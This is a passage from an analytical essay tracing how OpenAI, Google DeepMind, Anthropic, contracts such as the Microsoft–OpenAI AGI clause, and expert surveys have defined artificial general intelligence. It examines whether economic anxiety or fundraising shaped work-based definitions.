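At least one senior person at OpenAI, Clark, was thinking hard about job losses in the month the Charter appeared. This is the best early evidence for the hypothesis about economic anxiety, but it is weak. Clark discussed jobs without mentioning the Charter's definition, and he introduced the Charter as a guide to how OpenAI approached its mission. He also complained at length that nobody had good measurements of AI progress. That would be another reason to favor a definition based on work, but he didn't make that connection either.

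In 2019, OpenAI founders Brockman and Sutskever kept the Charter's definition of AGI in *The OpenAI Mission* but changed "highly autonomous systems" to "automated systems". Taken literally, this is a weaker requirement, since a payroll program is automated but not highly autonomous. They compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company", arguing that companies already surpass the abilities of individual people and can do great good or great harm depending on their goals and whether anyone keeps them in check. One danger they saw in AGI was an economy that grows out of control without making human lives better.

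Someone who pictures AGI as a company might well measure it the way people measure companies, by the value of what it produces. This is an inference, because Brockman and Sutskever didn't say where the phrase came from. In the same post they described AGI as "a machine that thinks", which could serve as a cognitive definition.

Some of OpenAI's own researchers seem to have regarded the definition of AGI as an open question. In OpenAI's podcast episode *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), the researcher Szymon Sidor recalled conversations from "a few years ago" in which he and Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, were still trying to work out what their definition might be. One candidate was a model that could solve every problem on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Sidor reasoned that such a model should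 be able to disrupt every field that people can describe mathematically. Under this definition, the test for AGI is mathematical, and economic disruption is an expected consequence of AGI.

### Smarter than humans

In early 2023, a few months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI restated its mission in an essay on planning for AGI. It defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that no longer mentioned work.

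The new wording is no easier to test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans the system has to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. She also objects to the Charter's wording, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. But someone trying to apply the Charter could at least start with a table of occupations and wages, and there is no obvious equivalent for "generally smarter".

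In 2023, OpenAI dropped work from its definition of AGI and mentioned job displacement separately, as one of several questions society would have to face. This change counts against the hypothesis that economic anxiety pushed definitions of AGI toward labor substitution. ChatGPT had just shown millions of people what a language model could do with an office task, so if the hypothesis were right, this would have been a natural time for OpenAI to emphasize work.

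The essay is better evidence that OpenAI didn't feel bound to a single definition of AGI than that it wanted to hide the one in its Charter. The reverse of the hypothesis is still possible, because a company whose product frightens workers may not want to define its goal as outperforming them. But OpenAI left the Charter online with its original wording, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to hide that definition.

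In the 2023 essay, OpenAI also called AI that could speed up science "a special case worth thinking about", one that perhaps mattered more than everything else. It wrote that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. OpenAI described the first AGI as just one point on a continuum of intelligence, so in this account, when AI begins to speed up its own development could matter more than when it becomes AGI.

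In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a five-level scale of AI capability. From lowest to highest, the levels are chatbots; "reasoners", which solve problems about as well as a highly educated person; "agents", which can act on a user's behalf for days; "innovators", which help to invent things; and "organizations", which can do the work of an entire organization. The top level is close to the hyper-effective company that Brockman and Sutskever had imagined five years earlier. The order implies that AI would contribute to invention before it could replace a whole firm, so a definition of AGI based on automating research could be met before one based on replacing human labor.

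### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Levels of AGI, which Google DeepMind researchers published in November 2023, grades systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do, instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. A general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, "Expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" if it reaches the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging", for systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The paper places ChatGPT at this level, so on its scale a low grade of AGI already existed.

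This settles several questions that OpenAI's Charter left open. It compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, excludes physical tasks, and judges a system by what it can do, even if nobody deploys it. It rates autonomy on a separate scale, because people may prefer to use a very capable system as a tool. The researchers wanted tests to include tasks that people value in real life, but specified that the value need not be economic.

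They did not supply the tests, which left open which tasks to use. Google DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy of cognitive abilities is an attempt to answer that question. A 2025 paper on AGI safety from the company took the 99th percentile of skilled adults as the level to plan for. The standard became higher and more detailed, but it remained cognitive. If economic anxiety was moving definitions across the industry toward labor, it had no visible effect on Google DeepMind's.

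Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to avoid the term AGI, which he considers imprecise and too associated with science fiction and hype. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he wrote instead of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics. It could use every tool a remote worker has, including text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and could work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each thinking perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

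The first property is cognitive, and the next two come close to the job description of a remote employee. The millions of copies are more unusual. The tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use would give a system the same score whether there was one copy of it or a million, but the number of copies would matter a great deal to an economy or an army. In the essay, Amodei was mainly interested in how quickly so many copies might cure diseases and make other discoveries. That depends as much on their number and speed as on their ability, so "powerful AI" mostly describes a scientific workforce.

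### The automated researcher

By 2025 OpenAI's leaders were talking about research in a similar way. In the podcast with Sidor, Pachocki explained that conversing naturally, solving mathematics problems and doing research had once seemed like the same distant thing, but had turned out to be separate abilities, some of which AI acquired before others. A model had just performed at gold-medal level on the mathematical olympiad, a milestone the two had long discussed. Since single tests like this were becoming less informative, Pachocki looked to AI's effect on the world, and he thought first of automating the discovery of new technology. OpenAI was pursuing an automated researcher "as a priority". He added that a company full of AI researchers naturally thinks a lot about automating its own work.

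On October 28, 2025, in a livestream about its new corporate structure, OpenAI (2025) announced target dates for two internal goals. Pachocki said the company hoped to have "AI research interns" that could meaningfully speed up its researchers by September 2026, and a "fully automated AI researcher" that could complete larger research projects on its own by March 2028. He estimated that current models could handle tasks that take people about five hours. He also warned that the dates might be quite wrong, and chief executive Sam Altman added that OpenAI had set goals and "missed them miserably before".

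A viewer then asked when AGI would happen. Pachocki answered that people would look back on these years as the transition. Researchers had once imagined a single moment with a before and an after, but it had proved more continuous than that. Altman called the term AGI "hugely overloaded". He thought it more useful to aim for an automated researcher by March 2028, and define what that meant, than to "try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". The target had taken over what a definition of AGI might have done, which was to tell everyone what the company was trying to build. (The distinction was hard to keep up. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* carried a headline promising "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028".)

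In its report on the livestream, the news site The Information said that an AI that does research to improve itself had long been the "holy grail" of companies like OpenAI. The idea also resembles Good's 1965 argument, but OpenAI's target is lower, since a system could do all the work of a human AI researcher without setting off an intelligence explosion.

Six months later, Altman (2026) set out what the company stood for in *Our principles*, published on April 26, but did not define AGI. He used the term twice, once in the mission statement and once in a reference to "other AGI efforts", compared with twelve times in the Charter. He also wrote of "truly general AI" and "superintelligence" without defining either.

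Desmarais (2026) compared OpenAI's Charter with its new principles in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and concluded that the company cared less about AGI than it used to and more about distributing its technology widely. She also noticed that the Charter's commitment to stop competing with a safer project was missing from the new principles. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't explain this omission. Since the Charter remains posted, it is unclear whether the commitment still holds. Desmarais quotes a possible reason for the change of emphasis from Altman's blog that month. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and he proposed sharing the technology so that nobody has the ring.

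The economy is prominent in the April principles. Altman suggested that governments might need "new economic models" so that everyone could share in the value AI creates. If public worry about jobs influenced the document, it most likely influenced this suggestion, though he mentions neither jobs nor unemployment. It would then have affected a policy proposal without changing what AGI means.

In June the company again made the automated researcher central to its plans. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, predicted that within a few years AI doing AI research would become "the determining factor of the pace of progress". Their three goals were to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". In this last goal, "AGI" seems to mean a very good assistant, which is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's description of AGI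 as a transition.

They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. People would still decide what is worth doing. This is compatible with the Charter, though it may sound like a retreat from it. A company could build systems that outperform people at most valuable work and still hope that people keep a good deal of it, though employers may not share that hope.

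OpenAI's target for March 2028 also became less ambitious. In October 2025 the target was a fully automated researcher. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki expected that by then AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". A company could meet this later goal while still being far from a fully automated researcher.

The first deadline was in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September 6, announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

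Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures measure how much the agents are used, not the quality of their work. OpenAI also measured success, which generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are also much shorter than the few days in the definition.

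Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The objection is fair, because Pachocki had described the interns in the October livestream only as "quite capable" and able to accelerate researchers meaningfully, which left OpenAI some room to later choose a more exact standard that it could meet. The new definition is still much closer to an operational one than anything the company has written about AGI, since it specifies a kind of task, a length of time and a degree of supervision. If OpenAI added a required success rate and a limit on interventions, an outside evaluator with access to the systems could check the claim.

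An intern-level AI also falls well short of AGI defined as the automation of research. OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. It said it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### The "AGI era"

Three days before that announcement, Brockman had welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and expected that people looking back in a few years would date its creation to about this time and perhaps to this model. Siegler noticed that Altman, too, was describing the moment as if in hindsight, which is convenient because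 nobody can yet check such a judgment.

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the announcement with the Charter's definition, the obvious standard for OpenAI. Information Age reports that Brockman stressed Astra's ability to control a computer by filling in forms, working through spreadsheets and moving around web pages, often faster than any person. He did not argue that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The ability he described is relevant to office work, but judging whether it extends to "most" valuable work would require knowing which jobs consist mainly of such tasks and how often Astra gets them right.

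Altman had used a different standard. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him telling customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". Yet on the *Sources* podcast he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Sources' *Trailer* dates the episode's release to September 1, two days before Brockman used the term AGI to close the launch briefing.

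Brockman's and Altman's statements are consistent if AGI has no fixed meaning for either man. Each can call the term vague and still use it for whatever impresses him most about the new model. For Brockman, that was its ability to operate software, and for Altman, its ability to invent. Their statements gave little indication of whether OpenAI had met its own definition of AGI.

Outside researchers had their own standards. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a good objection to a definition that requires all human cognitive abilities, but a weak one to the Charter's, because few employers pay for what an eight-year-old can do. Goertzel, who had tried the model, told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did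 nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Under the Charter, that speed might be enough to count as outperforming him.

Brockman made his remark about a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. The term still matters formally to some extent because it is in OpenAI's mission. At the restructuring in October 2025, Altman said that the new for-profit company would be bound to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and, on safety, only to that mission. If AGI is a spiritual concept, it is hard to say what that obligation covers.

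### Do companies choose definitions to raise money?

Altman's phrase "marketing term" is close to what some critics have said for years. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mainly suit "the economic arrangements" of the people and organizations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe following. They cite as examples the Charter's definition and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". In their view, the vagueness lets technology executives promise endless abundance and avoid accountability while collecting billions in private and public money.

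*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why hype about AGI lasts. In ordinary hype, a company makes a large promise, investors hurry in for fear of missing out, and disappointment soon follows when the product falls short. "Deep hype" lasts because it promises to transform civilization at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise in the present. A promise this vague also appeals to more kinds of people than one about a narrow product, since each can imagine a different result. Its promoters can revise it when something goes wrong, while a narrow promise is hard to revive after a failure. Vague promises suit venture capitalists, who look for companies with no immediate profit and a small chance of enormous growth.

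Circumstantial evidence suggests a link between OpenAI's definitions of AGI and its need for money. Brockman and Sutskever published their version of the definition on the day OpenAI announced a new legal structure, which they said was meant in particular "to raise more capital". In the 2025 livestream, Altman disclosed commitments to build infrastructure costing a total of about $1.4 trillion over many years, and said OpenAI would need much more if the research Pachocki had described succeeded. In the April 2026 principles, he defended "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small".

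OpenAI's definitions don't change with its need for money. The Charter's wording appeared about a year before the 2019 restructuring, so that particular fundraising effort can't have produced it, although the Charter already mentioned a need for "substantial resources". When OpenAI restructured in 2019, Brockman and Sutskever kept the economic phrase and changed only the words before it. At the next big restructuring, in 2025, Altman offered the automated researcher instead of a definition. If investors had been demanding a definition based on replacing labor, he would have had reason to repeat it then.

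Defining AGI by the work it can do has a clear commercial advantage. An investor can estimate the size of the market for "most economically valuable work" by adding up wages, but can't do the same for "generally smarter than humans". If OpenAI chose the Charter's wording for this reason, the phrase should appear more often in what it tells investors privately than in its public statements. Testing this would require access to its pitch documents.

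The deep-hype argument explains why companies keep the term AGI better than it explains why they prefer one definition. It fits Brockman's "gray, fuzzy thing" and the April principles, which leave AGI undefined, very well. It doesn't fit the automated researcher, because OpenAI set a date of September 2026 for it. Outsiders could check then whether the company had what it promised, even if they had to rely on the company's own figures. Belsunces Gonçalves also relies on a theoretical reading of selected statements and documents and doesn't compare companies that used vague language with similar ones that didn't, so we can't tell from it how much money the vagueness raised.

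OpenAI has mostly answered the charge by explaining its motives. In the 2023 essay, it cited the nonprofit that governed the company and a cap on shareholder returns, which was intended to remove the incentive to capture value without limit. That answer is somewhat weaker now, because Altman said in 2025 that the new for-profit arm would "operate more like a normal company", although the nonprofit kept control. In 2026 he attributed the spending to a belief in "universal prosperity", which he thought would require huge amounts of cheap computing.

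He may well be sincere. Someone who believes that AGI is coming and will benefit everyone has good reason to raise as much money as possible to build it, so he would act and speak in much the same way whether he was sincere or just trying to raise money. His definition of AGI would make little difference either. A company that needs $1.4 trillion of infrastructure will want investors to think AGI is near, whether it defines AGI as a machine that does most jobs, one that is smarter than people or one that does research.

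## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included terms that became known as the AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights once OpenAI had built AGI. Both companies therefore had a large financial interest in what the term meant in the contract, although OpenAI can change how it describes AGI in public without owing anyone money.

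### How the clause worked

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing but didn't want to become a product company, so it offered to license some of its technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft was paying for the technology OpenAI produced on the way to AGI, while OpenAI would keep AGI itself.

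Microsoft's investment in OpenAI eventually reached $13 billion. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said its rights ran through 2030. It could use OpenAI's models and infrastructure in its own products, such as the assistant Copilot, and the two companies shared revenue. OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, ran only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

All of this depended on OpenAI not having reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had. Once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would.

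Reports differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* cites a New York Times report that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology at AGI. But The Decoder relays a claim by a source of The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that source was right, declaring AGI would have given OpenAI less leverage over Microsoft than people thought.

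Outsiders didn't learn how the 2019 contract defined AGI until 2026, when the 36-page document became an exhibit in a lawsuit. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract used the Charter's definition almost word for word. The phrase "most economically valuable work" can stay vague for years in a mission statement, but under a contract somebody may have to decide on a particular day whether a particular system qualifies.

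### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies added a profit test to their definition of AGI. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes, that under the agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, which came to about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's account of the same report, the rest of the definition was much like the Charter's, so a system would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

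The $100 billion figure seems less arbitrary given that OpenAI had capped its investors' returns. That amount would let it pay its early backers everything it would ever owe them. This makes it a reasonable point to end their claim on the technology, though it is an odd test of whether a machine is generally intelligent.

Two hypothetical systems show the difficulty. The first can choose which advertisement to show each person but can't do anything else, even write a letter. It earns $10 billion in profit a year for ten years. The second can plan and carry out research in any science as well as the best human teams. Its owner considers it too dangerous to sell, runs it only in its own laboratory, and spends $5 billion a year on it.

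heise online describes the test as requiring profits that a company has actually earned. On that reading, the advertising system would count as AGI after ten years, while the research system would never count, however capable it became.

The wording that The Information reported is about the *ability* to generate profits, which changes the result. The advertising system now passes as soon as a credible forecast puts its total profits at $100 billion. The research system might pass too, since plenty of companies would pay for its work, but someone would have to estimate the earnings of a product that nobody sells, at prices nobody has set. (This is the distinction between feasibility and adoption again, applied to profits instead of jobs.)

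Adding the Charter-like condition excludes the advertising system, because placing advertisements doesn't make up most of the valuable work people do. It may also exclude the research system, since most paid work isn't research.

On any of these readings, the profit test depends partly on factors outside the system. If a competitor gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's expected profits would collapse, and a system that had qualified as AGI might no longer qualify, even though its abilities had not changed.

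The test would also have been very hard to meet in time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, and Microsoft's rights ran through 2030. If only realized profits counted, OpenAI would have had to average $50 billion a year in its first two profitable years. That would have protected Microsoft well against an early declaration of AGI, which may have been the point of adding the number.

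### The expert panel

The companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27 percent. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Less would depend on the panel's verdict, however, because Microsoft's license to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, in which AGI doesn't appear.

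| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | through 2032, exclusive until AGI | through 2032, not exclusive |
| Access to confidential research methods | through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that comes first | not mentioned |
| Cloud for OpenAI's API | Azure only, until AGI | any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |

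The panel addressed the obvious objection to the earlier arrangement, that OpenAI decided for itself whether it had reached AGI, but left the definition of AGI unchanged. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies named no panel members and published neither criteria nor a definition. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI declined a request for further details.

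The panel also had no role until OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had built something like the hypothetical research system and chosen not to disclose it, then under the published terms the panel could not have asked whether it was AGI.

The two chief executives also disagreed on what the panel should look for. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed a different benchmark, 10 percent growth in the world economy. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. He evidently didn't mean this as a declaration that would start the process in the contract.

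On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal still stood. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but didn't say what the definition was (OpenAI, 2026). It is still unclear whether the $100 billion test was part of the definition by then.

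### Why dates replaced AGI

Two months later the companies dropped the condition. Under the terms of April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. As Quartz (2026) explains, Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before working out what each side owes.

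Both companies might want this because of the sums involved. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue. If that revenue were $100 billion a year (an invented figure), a verdict one year earlier would save OpenAI $20 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. With that much money at stake, each side could hire many expert witnesses and would find respectable definitions of AGI to support its position.

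Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers agree to cover an insurer's losses from a rare disaster in return for regular payments. Early bonds were vague about which losses counted, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years. Issuers have since moved toward triggers such as the wind speed at a specified place. Similarly, a drug company that buys another may owe an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date.

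These triggers work because somebody outside the deal already records the event for other reasons, so the parties only have to look up the answer. The weather station would measure the wind and the regulator would rule on the drug anyway. Nobody keeps an official record of whether AGI exists, so Microsoft and OpenAI had to create an authority to decide, with billions of dollars depending on its decision.

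A date is easier to check than even the wind speed. The disadvantage is that it has no connection with the event that the clause was originally about. Wind speed is at least a rough guide to hurricane damage. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have a license to it for about four more years, and if OpenAI builds it in 2033, the license will already have expired. The idea of 2019, that Microsoft would get everything except AGI, is gone. (Most of it had gone by October 2025, when Microsoft's license was extended to models built after AGI.)

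In its announcement, OpenAI gave predictability and flexibility as the reasons for the change. The analysts Foley quotes suggested more specific reasons. Wes Miller thought the change might distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in its customers, and David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while working with Anthropic.

OpenAI's plan to sell stock is another likely reason for the new terms. Reuters had already pointed out that gaining or losing a fifth of revenue would make a big difference to a company preparing to go public. Investors can forecast a capped payment that ends in 2030 much more easily than one that ends when unnamed experts recognize AGI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) on June 8, six weeks after the new terms. Neither company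 has said that the planned IPO was why they changed the terms.

Under the new terms, Brockman's remark in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI cost Microsoft nothing.

### Amazon's investment

An AGI condition may have been added to another OpenAI contract while the one in the Microsoft contract was being phased out. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relays a report from The Information about terms that the companies were still negotiating in February. Amazon would invest $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an IPO. SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to invest $30 billion in three installments, and Reuters mentions no AGI condition for either.

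The companies announced the deal two days later. Amazon's filings with the US securities regulator confirm the IPO condition but do not disclose the other one. GeekWire found that a "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige Amazon to buy all its remaining shares within five business days, and that the event's definition was blacked out. A later Amazon filing, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), refers only to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones".

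Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a signal that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. He may have meant that, but his statement only rules out new deals that end at AGI, as Microsoft's rights would have. Amazon's second payment would have started at AGI, so a milestone of that kind is consistent with what he said.

Amazon has now paid, but it is still unknown which milestones released the money. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, a July 31 filing shows that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, notes that OpenAI hadn't gone public by then and that Amazon didn't name the milestones.

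Possibly none did, since Amazon was free to buy the shares whenever it wanted. That seems the better explanation for at least the $13.7 billion, because a funding event would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, and by the end of June it had bought less than half. The exception would be an event in the last days of the quarter, with some purchases made before the quarter ended and some after. The only evidence for an AGI condition in Amazon's deal is therefore one press report about a draft.

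### The lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and Microsoft brought the 2019 contract to light. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. Because AGI is part of that mission, a court might have had to decide what the term means.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers steered the trial away from that question. She told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and that it was about broken promises, The Information reported on the day of closing arguments. She also barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

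The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk testified that he recalled the founders discussing a for-profit arm with limited profits, which would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". This condition would have been far more drastic than Microsoft's AGI clause, because reaching AGI would have ended the for-profit business altogether. "Figured out" would also have been no easier to apply than the Charter's wording.

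After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The judge agreed and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", DW reports. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was based on a deadline, it did not settle what AGI means or whether OpenAI had kept its promises about it.

### Was public anxiety a motive?

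The trial exhibits are the best available record of what OpenAI's founders worried about in private, which was mainly control. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an email from September 2017 in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he might become the dictator. In 2022 Altman wrote to Musk about preserving a way to "give the AGI to humanity". A clause that kept AGI out of Microsoft's hands fits this concern well, and heise online says the clause was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI.

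Some of the founders' concerns were economic. In its 2018 term sheet, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as a donation, because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". In Fortune's (2019) coverage of the Microsoft deal, Altman spoke of sharing AGI's economic benefits widely. He may have been thinking about lost jobs, but he could equally have been thinking about who gets rich.

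Two exhibits relate more closely to the fear of replacement. One concerns a $250,000 grant that Musk's office arranged in July 2017 for a study of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that people often propose as a remedy for automation. The grant had no apparent connection with any definition of AGI. The other is a November 2015 exchange about naming the new laboratory. Musk liked the idea of a Turing-related name but wanted to avoid referring to the Turing test, "as that sounds too much like we are replacing humans".

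That email is rare direct evidence that a founder chose his words with public unease in mind. It counts against the hypothesis, because the unease led him away from the language of replacement. But it is only one remark about a name, and Musk may not have been thinking of jobs in particular.

Lawyers selected the exhibits for a case about a charity, and the exhibits don't include the negotiators' discussions of the clause. Still, public opinion probably didn't influence terms that the public couldn't see. The companies kept the 2023 test confidential, and it became public only through a leak.

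Contracts are a rival explanation for the spread of work-based definitions, and the AGI clause in this one changed whenever the parties renegotiated. But the lawyers took their original definition from OpenAI's Charter. The contract's definition and OpenAI's public one later diverged. In 2023, OpenAI privately agreed to measure AGI by profit but told the public that AGI meant systems "generally smarter than humans".

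## Expert forecasts and the wording of survey questions

Forecasters have to define AGI, much as the lawyers who wrote the AGI clause did. If one expert expects AGI in 2035 and another in 2070, they may disagree about the technology or only be using the term differently. To find out, researchers have to ask both experts the same question, worded so that people could later agree on the answer.

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as AI able to do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. This definition is close to Nilsson's employment test but doesn't include his list of jobs.

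They were writing about a decade before ChatGPT, so public fear for jobs is a poor explanation for their wording. A more likely explanation is that they wanted to emphasize measurable performance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, gives this reason for defining AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above the human level.

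For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues gave researchers in machine learning, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields a list of ten criteria and asked which ones mattered to their use of the word "intelligence." Of the 303 who finished, about 86 percent chose generalization, meaning success with new types of data and situations. About 83 percent chose adaptability, and about the same share chose reasoning. Only 29 percent agreed that current systems were intelligent. Many people quit the survey just before the questions about intelligence, which Højer and colleagues take as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to say what they mean by the term.

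The researchers' favorite criteria are all cognitive, so their idea of intelligence does not seem to have shifted toward employment, although they couldn't choose the ability to do a job because it wasn't on the list. A forecaster using these criteria would still have to decide how much generalization is enough. The phrase "most human professions" at least allows a forecaster to start from a list of professions.

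### Tasks and occupations

The research group AI Impacts ran surveys on human-level AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the later two and compares them with the first. Both surveys went to researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. The 2022 survey covered two venues and got 738 responses, and the 2023 survey covered six and got 2,778. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports a 15 percent response rate for that year, with a $50 reward for taking part.

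AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform people at everything, without using the term AGI. It randomly gave each respondent one of two questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered a question about HLMI, defined here as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

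This HLMI shares a name with Müller and Bostrom's but is much harder to reach, because a machine must do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues confuse the two when they use the "most human professions" wording to describe AI Impacts' results.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent:

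| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates were more than sixty years apart in all three surveys. This is surprising, because a machine that can do every task a surgeon does can presumably do the surgeon's job.

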